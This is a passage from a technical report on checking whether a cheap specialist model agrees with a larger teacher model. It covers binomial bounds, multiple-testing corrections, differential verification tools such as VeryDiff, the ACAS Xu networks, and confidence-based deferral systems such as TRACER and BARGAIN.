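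Held-out inputs can also help identify individual answers that probably match the teacher's. In *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is an image classifier that runs a network on thousands of noisy copies of each image and returns the most common answer. The specialist processes the image once and predicts the share of copies that would receive each answer. On held-out images, *RRISE* compares the predicted share for the specialist's top answer with an exact binomial lower limit on the real share, then sets a safety margin large enough to cover nearly all of the overestimates. If the predicted share minus the margin is above one half, the specialist's answer matches the teacher's unless the image is one of the few whose overestimate exceeds the margin. However, the guarantee limits these exceptions as a share of all images, not of those that pass the check. If it allows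 5% and only half of the images pass, as many as 10% of those that pass could be exceptions.

### Choosing the specialist on the test sample

These limits assume that the developer finished the specialist before looking at the test sample. Suppose instead that the developer tests 100 candidates on the same 1,000 e-mails and keeps the best, and that every candidate has a true disagreement rate of 0.5%. Each candidate has a 0.67% chance of showing no disagreements in the sample. But if the candidates' disagreements are unrelated, there is a 49% chance that at least one candidate shows none. The developer would then report a limit of 0.3%, which is below the true rate.

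The usual correction for choosing among k candidates is to replace δ with δ/k. Each candidate's limit then fails with probability at most δ/k, so the chance that any of the k limits fails is at most δ. For a perfect score, the corrected limit is

1 − (δ/k)^(1/n), or approximately ln(k/δ)/n.

| Candidates tested on the same 1,000 inputs | Limit if the chosen one has no disagreements | Limit if it has 20 |
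|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 0.53% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 0.76% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.99% | 4.3% |

The limit grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of k. Another option is to choose the specialist on 500 of the inputs and test only that one on the other 500. If it has no disagreements in the test, its limit at 95% confidence is 0.60%, however many candidates there were. At that confidence level and with no disagreements, splitting the sample gives a lower limit when there are more than 20 candidates, but choosing on half the inputs makes a wrong choice more likely.

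The candidates can have unequal shares of δ. Langford describes giving a candidate that takes L bits to write down a share of 2⁻ᴸ, which works if the developer fixes the encoding before seeing the sample. A perfect score on n inputs then limits the disagreement rate to about (0.69·L + ln(1/δ))/n. For a 100-bit formula and 10,000 inputs, the limit is 0.7%, even if the developer used the same inputs to find the formula. A small network with a million 16-bit weights would need about 1.5 billion inputs for the same limit, so it makes more sense to test it on inputs kept out of training.

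### Testing again, and inputs that change

A similar problem arises when a specialist fails its test and the developer tests an improved version on the same e-mails. If the developer learns only whether each version passed, the correction for k candidates still works, with k as the largest number of versions the developer is prepared to test. If the developer also learns the number of disagreements, each of the 1,001 possible scores could lead to a different next version. Each round therefore multiplies the number of possible candidates by 1,001 and adds about 0.7 percentage points to the limit. If the developer trains the next version on the disagreements, the test sample has become training data, and the developer needs a new test sample.

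New samples do not solve the problem if the developer reports only the best result. With 20 separate tests at 95% confidence, there can be a 64% chance that at least one limit is too low. A developer who publishes a limit every month and wants all twelve in a year to hold with 95% confidence can use δ = 0.05/12 for each. Finding no disagreements in 1,000 inputs then gives a limit of 0.55% instead of 0.30%.

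The limit also applies only to the distribution that the sample came from. In the toy example, the specialist 1.1x had a disagreement rate of about 0.8% when 1% of its inputs were between 1 and 2. If that share rises to 10% after deployment, the rate rises to 7.8%, although neither function has changed. People sometimes change the inputs on purpose. A spammer who finds a phrase that the e-mail specialist always labels "immediate" will use it in every message. The teacher can also change, for example when a company updates the model behind its paid interface.

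Because the comparison needs no labels, a developer can repeat it after deployment by sending a random sample of the incoming e-mails to both models. A thousand e-mails a month are enough to calculate a new bound on the disagreement rate for that month, but the bound doesn't apply to the next month's e-mails.

### A specialist that certifies its teacher

So far the teacher has been the standard for judging the specialist. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, reverse this and use a simple model to prove something about the accuracy of a complicated one. If y is the true answer, then

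Pr[f(x) ≠ y] ≤ Pr[g(x) ≠ y] + Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)].

The teacher's error rate is at most the specialist's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree because, as noted earlier, their accuracies cannot differ by more than the disagreement rate. Adding upper limits on the specialist's error rate and the disagreement rate therefore gives an upper limit on the teacher's error rate. The limit on disagreement is the exact binomial one, which can be computed from unlabelled inputs alone. Kääriäinen and Langford (2005) used the same inequality in *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds* to extend guarantees from classifiers that answer partly at random to ordinary ones.

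This is useful when the teacher's own training has used up all the labelled data, which leaves none for testing it. There are theorems that limit a network's error rate from its training data alone, but for large networks the limits are often above 100%. They work much better for models that are simple in some precise sense. Bazinet and colleagues used three kinds:

- *Sample compression.* They trained a network on a small part of the labelled data. If they picked that part at random, the rest could serve as an ordinary test set. If an algorithm picked it, the limit had to include a correction for the number of possible choices.
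- *Model compression.* They trained a network on some of the data, then used the rest to train a small adjustment that takes only a few hundred bits to store. The correction depends on the number of bits, as in Langford's version.
- *PAC-Bayes.* They used a network that draws its weights at random around learned values each time it runs. The correction grows with the KL divergence between this distribution of weights and one chosen beforehand.

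These models are simple in the sense that the theorems require, but many were as large as the teacher. In the first experiments, they also learned from true labels and did not imitate the teacher. The teachers were a small image network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and an 18-layer one for CIFAR-10. The table gives upper limits on the teachers' error rates at 99% confidence, averaged over five runs:

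| How they obtained the limit | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample compression, random choice | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Sample compression, Pick-To-Learn algorithm | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Sample compression, best other algorithm | 21.50% | 81.72% |
| Model compression | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Earlier theorem, based on dividing up the inputs | 86.55% | 90.58% |
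| (Teacher's measured test error) | 0.50% | 5.84% |

Another earlier theorem, based on the size of the network's weights, gave a limit of about 300 million per cent for the digits. The new limits are far lower, but on CIFAR-10 even the lowest is three times the measured error.

More data would not close this gap, because the inequality counts every disagreement as a possible teacher error. When the simple model is weaker than the teacher, most disagreements are the simple model's mistakes, and the inequality counts those twice. The disagreement rate is at least the difference between the two error rates, so the bound on the teacher's error cannot be lower than twice the simple model's error rate, minus the teacher's error rate. For model compression on CIFAR-10, where the simple model's test error was 14.95%, this minimum is about 24%. The method also cannot show that a teacher is better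 than the model used to certify it.

When labelled test data exist, testing the teacher directly works better. Bazinet and colleagues measured disagreement on 10,800 digit images without using the labels. If the teacher's error rate on those images was also 0.5%, a direct test would have given an upper limit of about 0.7% on its true error rate. The researchers found that the disagreement limit was unstable with fewer than 1,000 images and improved little beyond one or two thousand.

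The language-model experiments used distillation, with DistilBERT and GPT-2 as teachers that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Each simple model was a frozen pretrained network with a trained adjustment of about 2 kilobytes. It learned partly from the teacher's answers to the same unlabelled reviews that Bazinet and colleagues used to measure disagreement, so they had to correct the disagreement term for selection as well.

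Bazinet and colleagues measured error with the Huber loss, which here ranges from 0 to 0.18. The limit was 0.059 for DistilBERT, with a measured loss of 0.012, and 0.152 for GPT-2, with a measured loss of 0.010. They count both limits as informative because they are below the maximum. But a model that always gives "positive" and "negative" a probability of one half each has a loss of 0.08, so the GPT-2 limit does not show that the teacher's probabilities are better than that model's. Both limits on the error rate were below the 50% expected from guessing.

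For someone who wants to replace a teacher, the most useful result may be that a limit on the disagreement rate between the two models also limits the difference between their error rates, with no guarantee needed for either model. When Bazinet and colleagues stored each weight of the two review classifiers in only 4 bits, the best versions had disagreement limits of about 2%. We can therefore conclude, without labelling any reviews, that these versions are at most about 2 percentage points less accurate than the originals on reviews of this kind.

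Bazinet and colleagues acknowledge that a good simple model for a very complex teacher can be hard to find. Their best bounds came from randomly chosen training data, which gives the developer little control over the result. They have not yet extended the method to text generation.

### Rare and severe disagreements

Suppose the models disagree on one input in a million. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 99.9% chance of missing this completely. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer needs

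n = ln(20) / 0.000001 ≈ 3 million

inputs without a single disagreement. For 99% confidence the number is 4.6 million. If one disagreement turns up, 95% confidence takes about 4.7 million inputs in total. At two cents per question, the price calculated earlier for a large model, running the teacher on 3 million inputs costs $60,000. A company that asks its question a million times a month would have to send every query to both models for three months, and would save nothing during that time.

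Whether such rare disagreements matter depends on how harmful they are, which the disagreement rate does not measure. Suppose most wrong labels waste a few minutes, but one kind leads a company to miss a legal deadline and lose $1 million. After 1,000 agreements, the limit of 0.3% allows for an average loss of up to $3,000 per e-mail. The true average is probably far lower, but this sample is too small to rule out a loss of $3,000.

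A developer who knows which inputs are dangerous can sample them separately. If one e-mail in 10,000 is about a legal deadline, then 299 such e-mails without a disagreement give an upper limit of 1% on the disagreement rate for that group. Disagreements on these e-mails therefore make up at most one in a million of all inputs. Showing this by sampling from all e-mails would take 3 million samples. The result does not cover other e-mails, including kinds that the developer has not thought of.

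## Proving agreement for every input in a region

A random sample can show that disagreements are rare, but only a proof covering the whole region can show that there are none. Proofs about neural networks are usually difficult because nobody can write down exactly what the network should do. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) points out that there is no mathematical definition of correctly recognizing a cat in an image. This problem does not arise for a specialist, because the teacher defines the right output for every input.

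### Two kinds of equivalence

For numerical outputs, f and g are *ε-equivalent* on a region D if

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in D.

If there are several outputs, the largest difference must stay below ε. In the toy example, 1.1x is ε-equivalent to its teacher on [0, 1] for any ε above 0.1, and on [0, 2] only for ε above 0.8.

Two classifiers are *top-1 equivalent* on D if they give the same top answer for every x in D. Their disagreement rate is then zero no matter how often each input occurs.

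Neither property implies the other. Two classifiers can have probabilities within 0.01 of each other and different top answers, as in the earlier example with 0.40 and 0.39. They can also agree on every top answer with very different probabilities. But the specialist must have the same top answer as the teacher if their logits are ε-equivalent and the teacher's top logit leads the others by at least 2ε. Each logit differs by less than ε between the two models, so the lead changes by less than 2ε and can't shrink to zero.

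### Bounding all the outputs at once

The simplest way to cover infinitely many inputs is to calculate with intervals instead of numbers. If x is anywhere in [0, 1], then x − 1 is in [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is in [0, 1] and ReLU(x − 1) is 0. The toy teacher's output is therefore in [0, 1], and the specialist's is in [0, 1.1]. These two intervals alone tell us only that the difference f(x) − g(x) is somewhere in [−1.1, 1], although its true range is [−0.1, 0].

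The bound is correct but nearly useless, because it compares the teacher's output at x = 0 with the specialist's at x = 1, although both always receive the same x. A *zonotope* preserves this connection by expressing every quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. Here one variable, s, is enough. The input is x = 0.5 + 0.5s, the teacher's output is also 0.5 + 0.5s, and the specialist's is 0.55 + 0.55s. The teacher's output minus the specialist's is therefore −0.05 − 0.05s, which ranges from −0.1 to 0, and this bound is exact.

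Zonotopes lose precision when a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative. On [0, 2] we have x = 1 + s, so the input of the second ReLU is s, and ReLU(s) is not a constant plus a multiple of s. The usual solution is to replace it with a band that contains it:

0.25 + 0.5s + 0.25r,

where r is a new variable between −1 and 1 that covers the error. The difference between teacher and specialist becomes 0.15 + 0.4s + 0.25r, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.8. The true range is −0.1 to 0.8.

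If a bound is too loose, the verifier can split the region and try again. In this example, splitting [0, 2] at 1 makes the bound exact, because the second ReLU is always off in one half and always on in the other. In a large network, however, the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

### Tracking the difference

Suppose one neuron of the teacher computes ReLU(x), the matching neuron of the specialist computes ReLU(1.1x), and x is in [−1, 1]. Each ReLU needs its own error variable, and the two cannot cancel, so subtracting the specialist's band from the teacher's gives a difference anywhere between −0.6 and 0.55. But the inputs of the two ReLUs never differ by more than 0.1, and a ReLU cannot increase a difference, so the outputs must also be within 0.1 of each other.

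*Differential verification* uses this kind of reasoning at every layer. Let a and b be the activations of the two networks at one layer, and W₁ and W₂ the weights of the next. The difference before the next ReLUs, leaving out the constant terms, is

W₁a − W₂b = W₁(a − b) + (W₁ − W₂)b.

The first term carries forward the difference so far, and the second adds the effect of the difference in weights. If the weights are similar, both terms stay small even when the activations are large.

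Paulsen and Wang (2020) show in *NEURODIFF* how much this helps by comparing a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each to a copy with its weights rounded to whole numbers. Each network takes two inputs, both ranging from −2 to 2.

| Method | Bounds on the difference in output |
|---|---|
| Bound each network, then subtract | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| Track the difference as an interval (the earlier tool ReluDiff) | −3.11 to 2.56 |
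| Let the bounds on each ReLU difference vary with its inputs | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| Also give a neuron's difference its own variable | −1.65 to 1.18 |

The last step helps because errors that depend on the same variable can partly cancel in later layers. NeuroDiff adds such variables selectively, since too many of them slow the calculation and can reduce the benefit.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas in a tool called VeryDiff. The tool computes one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference between the networks. In each pair of matching neurons, each ReLU can be always on, always off or undecided, which makes nine combinations. Only three of them add a new error variable to the third zonotope.

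### How hard the problem is

Deciding either kind of equivalence is *coNP-complete* for ReLU networks. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) proved this for ε-equivalence in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, and the VeryDiff paper proved it for top-1 equivalence. The class coNP consists of problems where a "no" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly, and the coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Here the evidence is a single input that violates the equivalence, which can be checked by running both networks on it.

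Finding an input that makes a network's output satisfy given constraints was already known to be hard. The 2021 proof builds a second network that differs from the first by at least ε only on such inputs, so any fast method for deciding ε-equivalence would also solve this problem quickly.

It follows that no algorithm can decide equivalence for all ReLU networks in polynomial time unless P equals NP. But the result does not show that the problem takes exponential time. Researchers often drew that kind of conclusion from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis that month with a machine-checked proof. The refutation does not by itself provide a fast verifier, since the 3-SAT problem that expresses a network can be much larger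 than the network.

Completeness is also about the hardest cases, so a particular specialist and teacher may still be easy to compare, especially on a small region where few ReLUs are undecided.

### What VeryDiff proved

Teuber and colleagues compared networks with their pruned copies. The table compares VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. The speed-ups cover only problems that both tools solved.

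| Networks and property | Problems | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, ε = 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| Handwritten digits, ε = 1 | 701 | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| Particle physics, confidence-based | 1,600 | 77 | 18 | 325 |

The figure of 517 may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN was set to spend most of its time on a preparatory step. α,β-CROWN was also better at finding inputs that disprove equivalence: it found 110 on the digit problems, compared with VeryDiff's 62.

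Most of VeryDiff's advantage on the digits came from tracking the difference. Without the third zonotope, it proved only 23 of the 701 problems.

The largest networks tested had three layers of 1,024 neurons and belonged to a harder set of digit problems, for which the researchers had retrained the networks after pruning. VeryDiff proved agreement in 484 of these 3,200 problems and disproved it in 310. The other three-quarters were unresolved after two minutes each. The regions were also small. Each contained either slightly altered versions of one image or versions where 15 to 24 chosen pixels could take any value.

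The proofs apply to exact arithmetic. Teuber and colleagues note that none of the available equivalence verifiers rigorously accounts for rounding errors, so agreement proved with almost no margin might not hold on a real computer.

### Why top-1 equivalence gains nothing

For top-1 equivalence, tracking the difference reduced the number of proofs from 895 to 885 on one set of digit problems. If the teacher's top answer leads another answer by m, and the specialist's lead is known to be within d of the teacher's, then the specialist's lead is at least m − d. Top-1 equivalence has to hold even where m is barely above zero, and there m − d is negative. A bound on the difference therefore cannot rule out a different top answer, and computing it only takes time away from splitting the region.

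The bound becomes useful if the proof has to cover only inputs where the teacher is confident. Teuber and colleagues therefore define *δ-top-1 equivalence*: the specialist must have the same top answer wherever the teacher's highest probability is at least δ. Every other answer then has a probability of at most 1 − δ, so the top logit leads by at least

ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

This is 2.2 for δ = 0.9 and 4.6 for δ = 0.99. If the two leads always differ by less than 2.2, the networks agree wherever the teacher is at least 90% confident.

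This property can hold over regions much larger than the set of small changes to one image. The particle-physics networks sort the debris of collisions at CERN into five classes. They have two or four hidden layers of 20 to 80 neurons, and the largest regions covered three standard deviations in every input. VeryDiff proved one network equivalent to its pruned copy at δ = 0.9 in five minutes. When it did not track the difference between the two networks, it covered only 19% of the region in ten minutes.

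However, most claims of this kind were false. VeryDiff found counterexamples for 1,427 of the 1,600 problems, partly because some pruned networks were poor copies, with accuracy as low as 33%, compared with about 75% for the originals. Some proofs held only at extreme confidence levels, such as 99.99999%, and so covered few inputs.

The definition is awkward for someone who wants to avoid running the teacher, because checking whether the teacher is confident requires running it. The mathematics works just as well with the two networks swapped. The proof would then cover inputs where the specialist is confident, which takes little compute to check.

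### Specialists with a different structure

Differential verification needs to match each neuron of the teacher with one in the specialist. This is possible after storing the weights at lower precision, which leaves the structure unchanged, and after pruning, because the verifier can replace the missing neurons with ones that always output zero. On small networks that classify rice grains, tracking the difference often made VeryDiff more than 100 times faster when the total weight difference was below 20, but the speedup shrank as the difference grew.

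A small network trained from random weights has no such correspondence with its teacher. Even if both have the same number of layers, neuron 7 in one is unrelated to neuron 7 in the other, so W₁ − W₂ is as large as the weights themselves. Pruned specialists are therefore easier to verify than distilled ones, an advantage that accuracy comparisons do not measure.

Some methods work on networks of different shapes, but they handle smaller problems. One translates both networks into a single optimization problem. Teuber and colleagues (2021) report that this worked on small cases, such as two digit-recognition networks with 84 ReLUs in total. Their own method sends a set of inputs through the first network, splitting the set whenever a ReLU could be on or off, and then sends each piece through the second. It was faster on four of five ε-equivalence benchmarks, but it makes many almost redundant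 splits when the two networks have nearly identical neurons.

A decision tree is easier to compare with a network, as long as each split compares one input with a threshold. Each leaf then covers a box of inputs and gives one answer, so an ordinary verifier only has to show that the teacher gives that answer throughout the box. A short formula is also easy to bound. In both cases, the main obstacle is the teacher's size.

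Proving agreement for only a share of the inputs in a region is easier than proving it for all of them. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) tracks the difference between a network and its pruned or lower-precision copy, then calculates a lower bound on the share of inputs where the difference stays within ε. It uses Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for variance, instead of Hoeffding's.

Li and colleagues illustrate the gain with an input x spread evenly over [−1, 1], where the difference between the two models is known to lie between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference stays within 0.5 for at least 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's raises this to 23.6%. The true share is at least about 78%, because the lower line is above −0.5 whenever x is above −0.56 and the upper line never reaches 0.5. This direct calculation is harder with hundreds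 of input variables, but the example shows how loose both guarantees can be. Sampling gives a similar guarantee for any pair of models, with a small chance of error, and usually needs far less computation.

Other recent tools apply difference tracking to one network with two similar inputs, to prove that small changes never alter its output much:

- TwoSafe, the tool of Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, builds on VeryDiff. It handled networks with 500 ReLUs in a layer, or six layers of 50, where the previous method had reached 15 ReLUs in total.
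- SABRE, from Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, splits a problem according to whether the difference between two matching neurons is positive or negative. It solved more of 817 test problems than methods that split on single neurons. The same kind of split might help when comparing two networks.

The largest of these networks are still far smaller than a language model. The VeryDiff tests include three layers of 1,024 neurons, about 3,000 in total, while the MLPs of Llama-3.2-1B contain about 131,000. Attention layers are also harder to verify because they multiply activations by each other. Researchers have proved a different kind of equivalence for much larger models. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares the same model written in two software frameworks, where the proof can rewrite one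 series of operations into the other.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype looked up its advice in a very large table. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian et al., 2016) trained neural networks to imitate the table, which reduced the storage needed by a factor of about 1,000. The version that verification researchers use has 45 networks of a few hundred neurons each, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

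These networks are specialists in this report's sense, trained to reproduce a table, and they are small enough for verifiers to settle most questions about them. VeryDiff compared the networks with copies that had lost 5% to 30% of their neurons, and it settled 303 of 306 problems within two minutes each. In 153 of these, the copy differed from the original by 0.05 or more somewhere in the region. Random sampling might have missed some of these cases, which are useful to know about before pruning a safety system. The comparison does not show how well either network matches the original table.

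Collision avoidance also depends on a series of decisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, analysed the networks in a closed loop, where each piece of advice changes the aircraft's course and so the next input. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience and another aircraft that flies straight, but still found situations that ended in a collision. These results do not by themselves show whether the table would have prevented the same collisions.

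A proof of top-1 equivalence would also hold in the closed loop. If the specialist and teacher always choose the same turn, they fly the same path from the same starting point, as long as they stay inside the region. Any collision the specialist had there would also happen with the teacher. A proof of ε-equivalence is not enough, because a small difference can change the advice when two scores are almost equal, and the paths then separate.

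### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

The verifiers above use no information about how a network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such information can shorten a proof. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. If we treat the transformer as the teacher and the rule "return the largest number" as the specialist, this minimum accuracy is also a minimum rate of agreement between them.

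The networks work in a simple way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, regardless of order, and copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues used more of this explanation in some proofs than in others:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million sequences | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
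| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.31% |
| Also replace some combinations with their worst case | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention scores more coarsely | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 31.6% |

The second strategy works because attention computes a weighted average. If the network is right on every sequence that combines the largest number, the last number and one other number from a given sequence, it must be right on that sequence too. This cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. The last two strategies take similar amounts of computation overall, because the final one saves work only on the attention scores.

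The strength of the shorter proofs' guarantees depends heavily on how they combine worst cases. Suppose we need the lowest value of a(x, y) + b(y, z) without trying every combination of x, y and z. We can minimize the two terms separately, but they may reach their minima at different values of y, while any real input has only one. If b depends mostly on y, it helps to move its average over z into the first term before minimizing. Without this step, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

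For proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher when the explanation described the network more accurately. But even a nearly perfect explanation leaves small unexplained remainders. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product follows one simple pattern about 620 times stronger than the next. Simplifying each matrix separately should then do little harm. But a proof that does not know how the four errors interact has to assume the worst combination, and the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Errors that build up in this way are probably also why tracking the difference helped VeryDiff less with four hidden layers than with two. (What the length of a proof says about the simplicity of a network is a separate question.)

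In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four ways of explaining networks and called compact proofs promising. Their judgement is not fully independent, since Jaburi helped write one of the original proofs.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, later verified part of a model the size of GPT-2, but had to change the model to do so. The part chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani removed the model's normalization layers, which barely affected its general performance, and replaced attention heads with short programs. The part that makes the choice then consisted of three connections. A solver confirmed in 67 seconds that this part matched a simple reference program on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list.

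Running the model on the 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check its choices. The proof adds exact arithmetic and a guarantee that changing each of the model's final activations by up to 0.01 never alters the choice, which covers infinitely many cases. The solver found a prompt outside the list where the match fails. Earlier attempts to find and verify a small part of the model had failed. In a nearly identical task with brackets, the extracted part matched the reference program exactly only when it included all 144 attention heads.

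## Sending hard inputs back to the teacher, and what it costs

Verifiers can prove full agreement only for small networks, so most specialists will disagree with their teachers on some inputs. A developer can avoid many of these disagreements by using the specialist's answer only when it is likely to match the teacher's and sending other inputs to the teacher, as NoScope does with uncertain video frames.

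The rule needs a confidence score a(x), usually between 0 and 1, and a threshold τ. The combined system, or hybrid, gives the answer

h(x) = g(x) if a(x) ≥ τ, and f(x) otherwise.

Passing an input to the teacher is called *deferral*. Two numbers describe how well the rule works:

- *Coverage* is the share of inputs that the specialist answers itself, Pr[a(x) ≥ τ].
- *Agreement on covered inputs* is Pr[g(x) = f(x) | a(x) ≥ τ].

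The hybrid can disagree with the teacher only on covered inputs, so its overall disagreement rate is the coverage multiplied by the disagreement rate on those inputs.

Suppose a developer runs both models on 1,000 e-mails. They agree on 597 of the 600 e-mails with scores of at least 0.95, on 240 of the 250 with scores between 0.8 and 0.95, on 80 of the 100 between 0.6 and 0.8, and on 28 of the 50 below 0.6.

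| Threshold | Coverage | Agreement on covered e-mails | Disagreement over all e-mails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.8 | 85% | 98.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.6 | 95% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| 0 | 100% | 94.5% | 5.5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 saves 100 calls to the teacher and adds 20 disagreements. This trade is possible only because the score is related to agreement. If the scores were random, agreement on covered e-mails would be about 94.5% at every threshold.

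The best confidence threshold depends on the costs of a mistake and a deferral. If a mistake costs L, a deferral costs c and the specialist is right with probability p, deferring has the lower expected cost when c < (1 − p)·L. The specialist should therefore answer only when p is at least 1 − c/L. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) sets the cost of deferring a support ticket at 1 and the cost of sending it to the wrong place at 5, which gives a threshold of 0.80. In seven of eight tests, a prompted language model did not reach that confidence on any of 1,000 tickets. In the other test, Claude Haiku reached it on 19 tickets and classified them all correctly, which cut the total cost by 1.9%. Even a well-chosen threshold may therefore save very little if the model rarely reaches it.

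### TRACER

Rida (2026), in *TRACER*, describes an open-source system that builds such a hybrid from a company's own records. Each time a company uses a language model to classify a text, it can keep the text and the answer, a pair that Rida calls a trace. TRACER uses the traces as training data:

1. It converts each text into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It trains several simple classifiers on the embeddings, such as logistic regression, decision trees and small networks, and keeps the one that best reproduces the teacher's labels on held-out traces.
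3. It trains an "acceptor", a second logistic regression, to predict whether the specialist will agree with the teacher. The acceptor uses the specialist's highest probability, its second highest, the gap between them, and the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are.
4. It tries every possible threshold on held-out traces and picks the one with the highest coverage for which agreement is at least a target α. If the specialist meets the target on all inputs, it can also run without the acceptor.
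5. It tests the result on traces that it has not used for training or for setting the threshold. The specialist goes into service only if agreement there is at least α and coverage is at least 5%. Otherwise the teacher continues to answer everything.

Rida tested TRACER on three tasks. In Banking77, the model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types of request, and in CLINC150 it sorts requests on many subjects into 150 types. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the teacher for both. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For this task, Rida used the true labels instead of a teacher's answers.

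| Task | Target α | Coverage | Agreement on covered test inputs | Accuracy of the hybrid | Accuracy of the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 80% or 85% | 100% | 89.4% | 80.4% | 81.0% |
| Banking77 | 90% | 96.1% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 81.0% |
| Banking77 | 95% | 83.2% | 95.9% | 81.6% | 81.0% |
| CLINC150 | 80% to 95% | 100% | 93.0% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| MNLI | 85% to 95% | 0% | | | |

On Banking77, raising the target from 85% to 95% sent 16.8% of the questions back to the teacher. TRACER mostly deferred vaguely worded questions. For example, it handled "What is the procedure for activating this card?" but deferred "How do I get started when I get my card?", although the teacher gave both the same label. The stricter target greatly improved fidelity but raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, because the teacher is wrong on 19% of the questions. A bank that cares only about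 accuracy might prefer to let the specialist answer everything.

On CLINC150, the specialist replaced the teacher completely even at the 95% target. Its agreement was 95.2% on the calibration data but only 93.0% on the 4,500 test inputs, a shortfall too large to be chance. Rida suggests that the two sets differ slightly in difficulty and recommends setting the target higher than the agreement one needs. The gate also leaves no margin for sampling error, since it compares the measured agreement with the target instead of using a binomial limit. Because it picks the passing candidate with the highest coverage, it tends to favour candidates that scored well on the held-out data by chance.

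TRACER's gate blocked deployment of a specialist for MNLI at all three targets tested, with 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples. A gate that always let a specialist through would have deployed a poor one.

The acceptor may not be necessary. A simpler rule, which defers whenever the specialist's highest probability is too low, covered 87.8% of Banking77 at the 95% target, with 95.1% agreement. Rida gave this rule the advantage of hindsight, so the comparison does not show which is better, but it provides no evidence that the acceptor helps.

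TRACER also retrains as new traces arrive. At the 95% target on Banking77, coverage rose from 73.4% after the first day's 2,001 traces to 82.6% after the fifth day. However, the system received the teacher's answer to every question on all five days, including questions that the specialist would have handled. In real use at 73% coverage, only about 530 of the next day's 2,000 questions would have reached the teacher, and those would have been unusually hard. Coverage might therefore grow more slowly, and the new traces would provide little evidence of whether the specialist still matches the teacher on the inputs it covers.

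Deferred questions can also help without retraining. In *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the stronger of two language models wrote reusable advice whenever it answered a deferred question. When similar questions came up, the system added the most relevant advice to the weaker model's prompt. This cut calls to the stronger model by up to 48%.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

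A developer who tries many thresholds on one sample and keeps the best may be choosing a lucky one. Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, avoid this problem with a method called BARGAIN. The user specifies a target T, such as 90% agreement, and a failure probability δ, such as 10%. BARGAIN then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the hybrid's answers match the teacher's on at least a share T of a given collection of records. It works as follows:

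1. It runs the specialist on every record and sorts the records by confidence. It then takes about 20 candidate thresholds, spaced so that each adds another 5% of the records.
2. Starting with the strictest threshold, it draws random records with scores above it and runs the teacher on them, one at a time.
3. Once it has enough evidence that agreement above this threshold is at least T, it moves to the next lower one.
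4. When a threshold looks unlikely to pass without a great many more samples, it stops and uses the last one that passed.

BARGAIN tests the 20 candidates in order and stops at the first one that fails, so it doesn't need to divide δ among them. It can end up with a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first bad one it reaches, and the probability of that mistake is at most δ.

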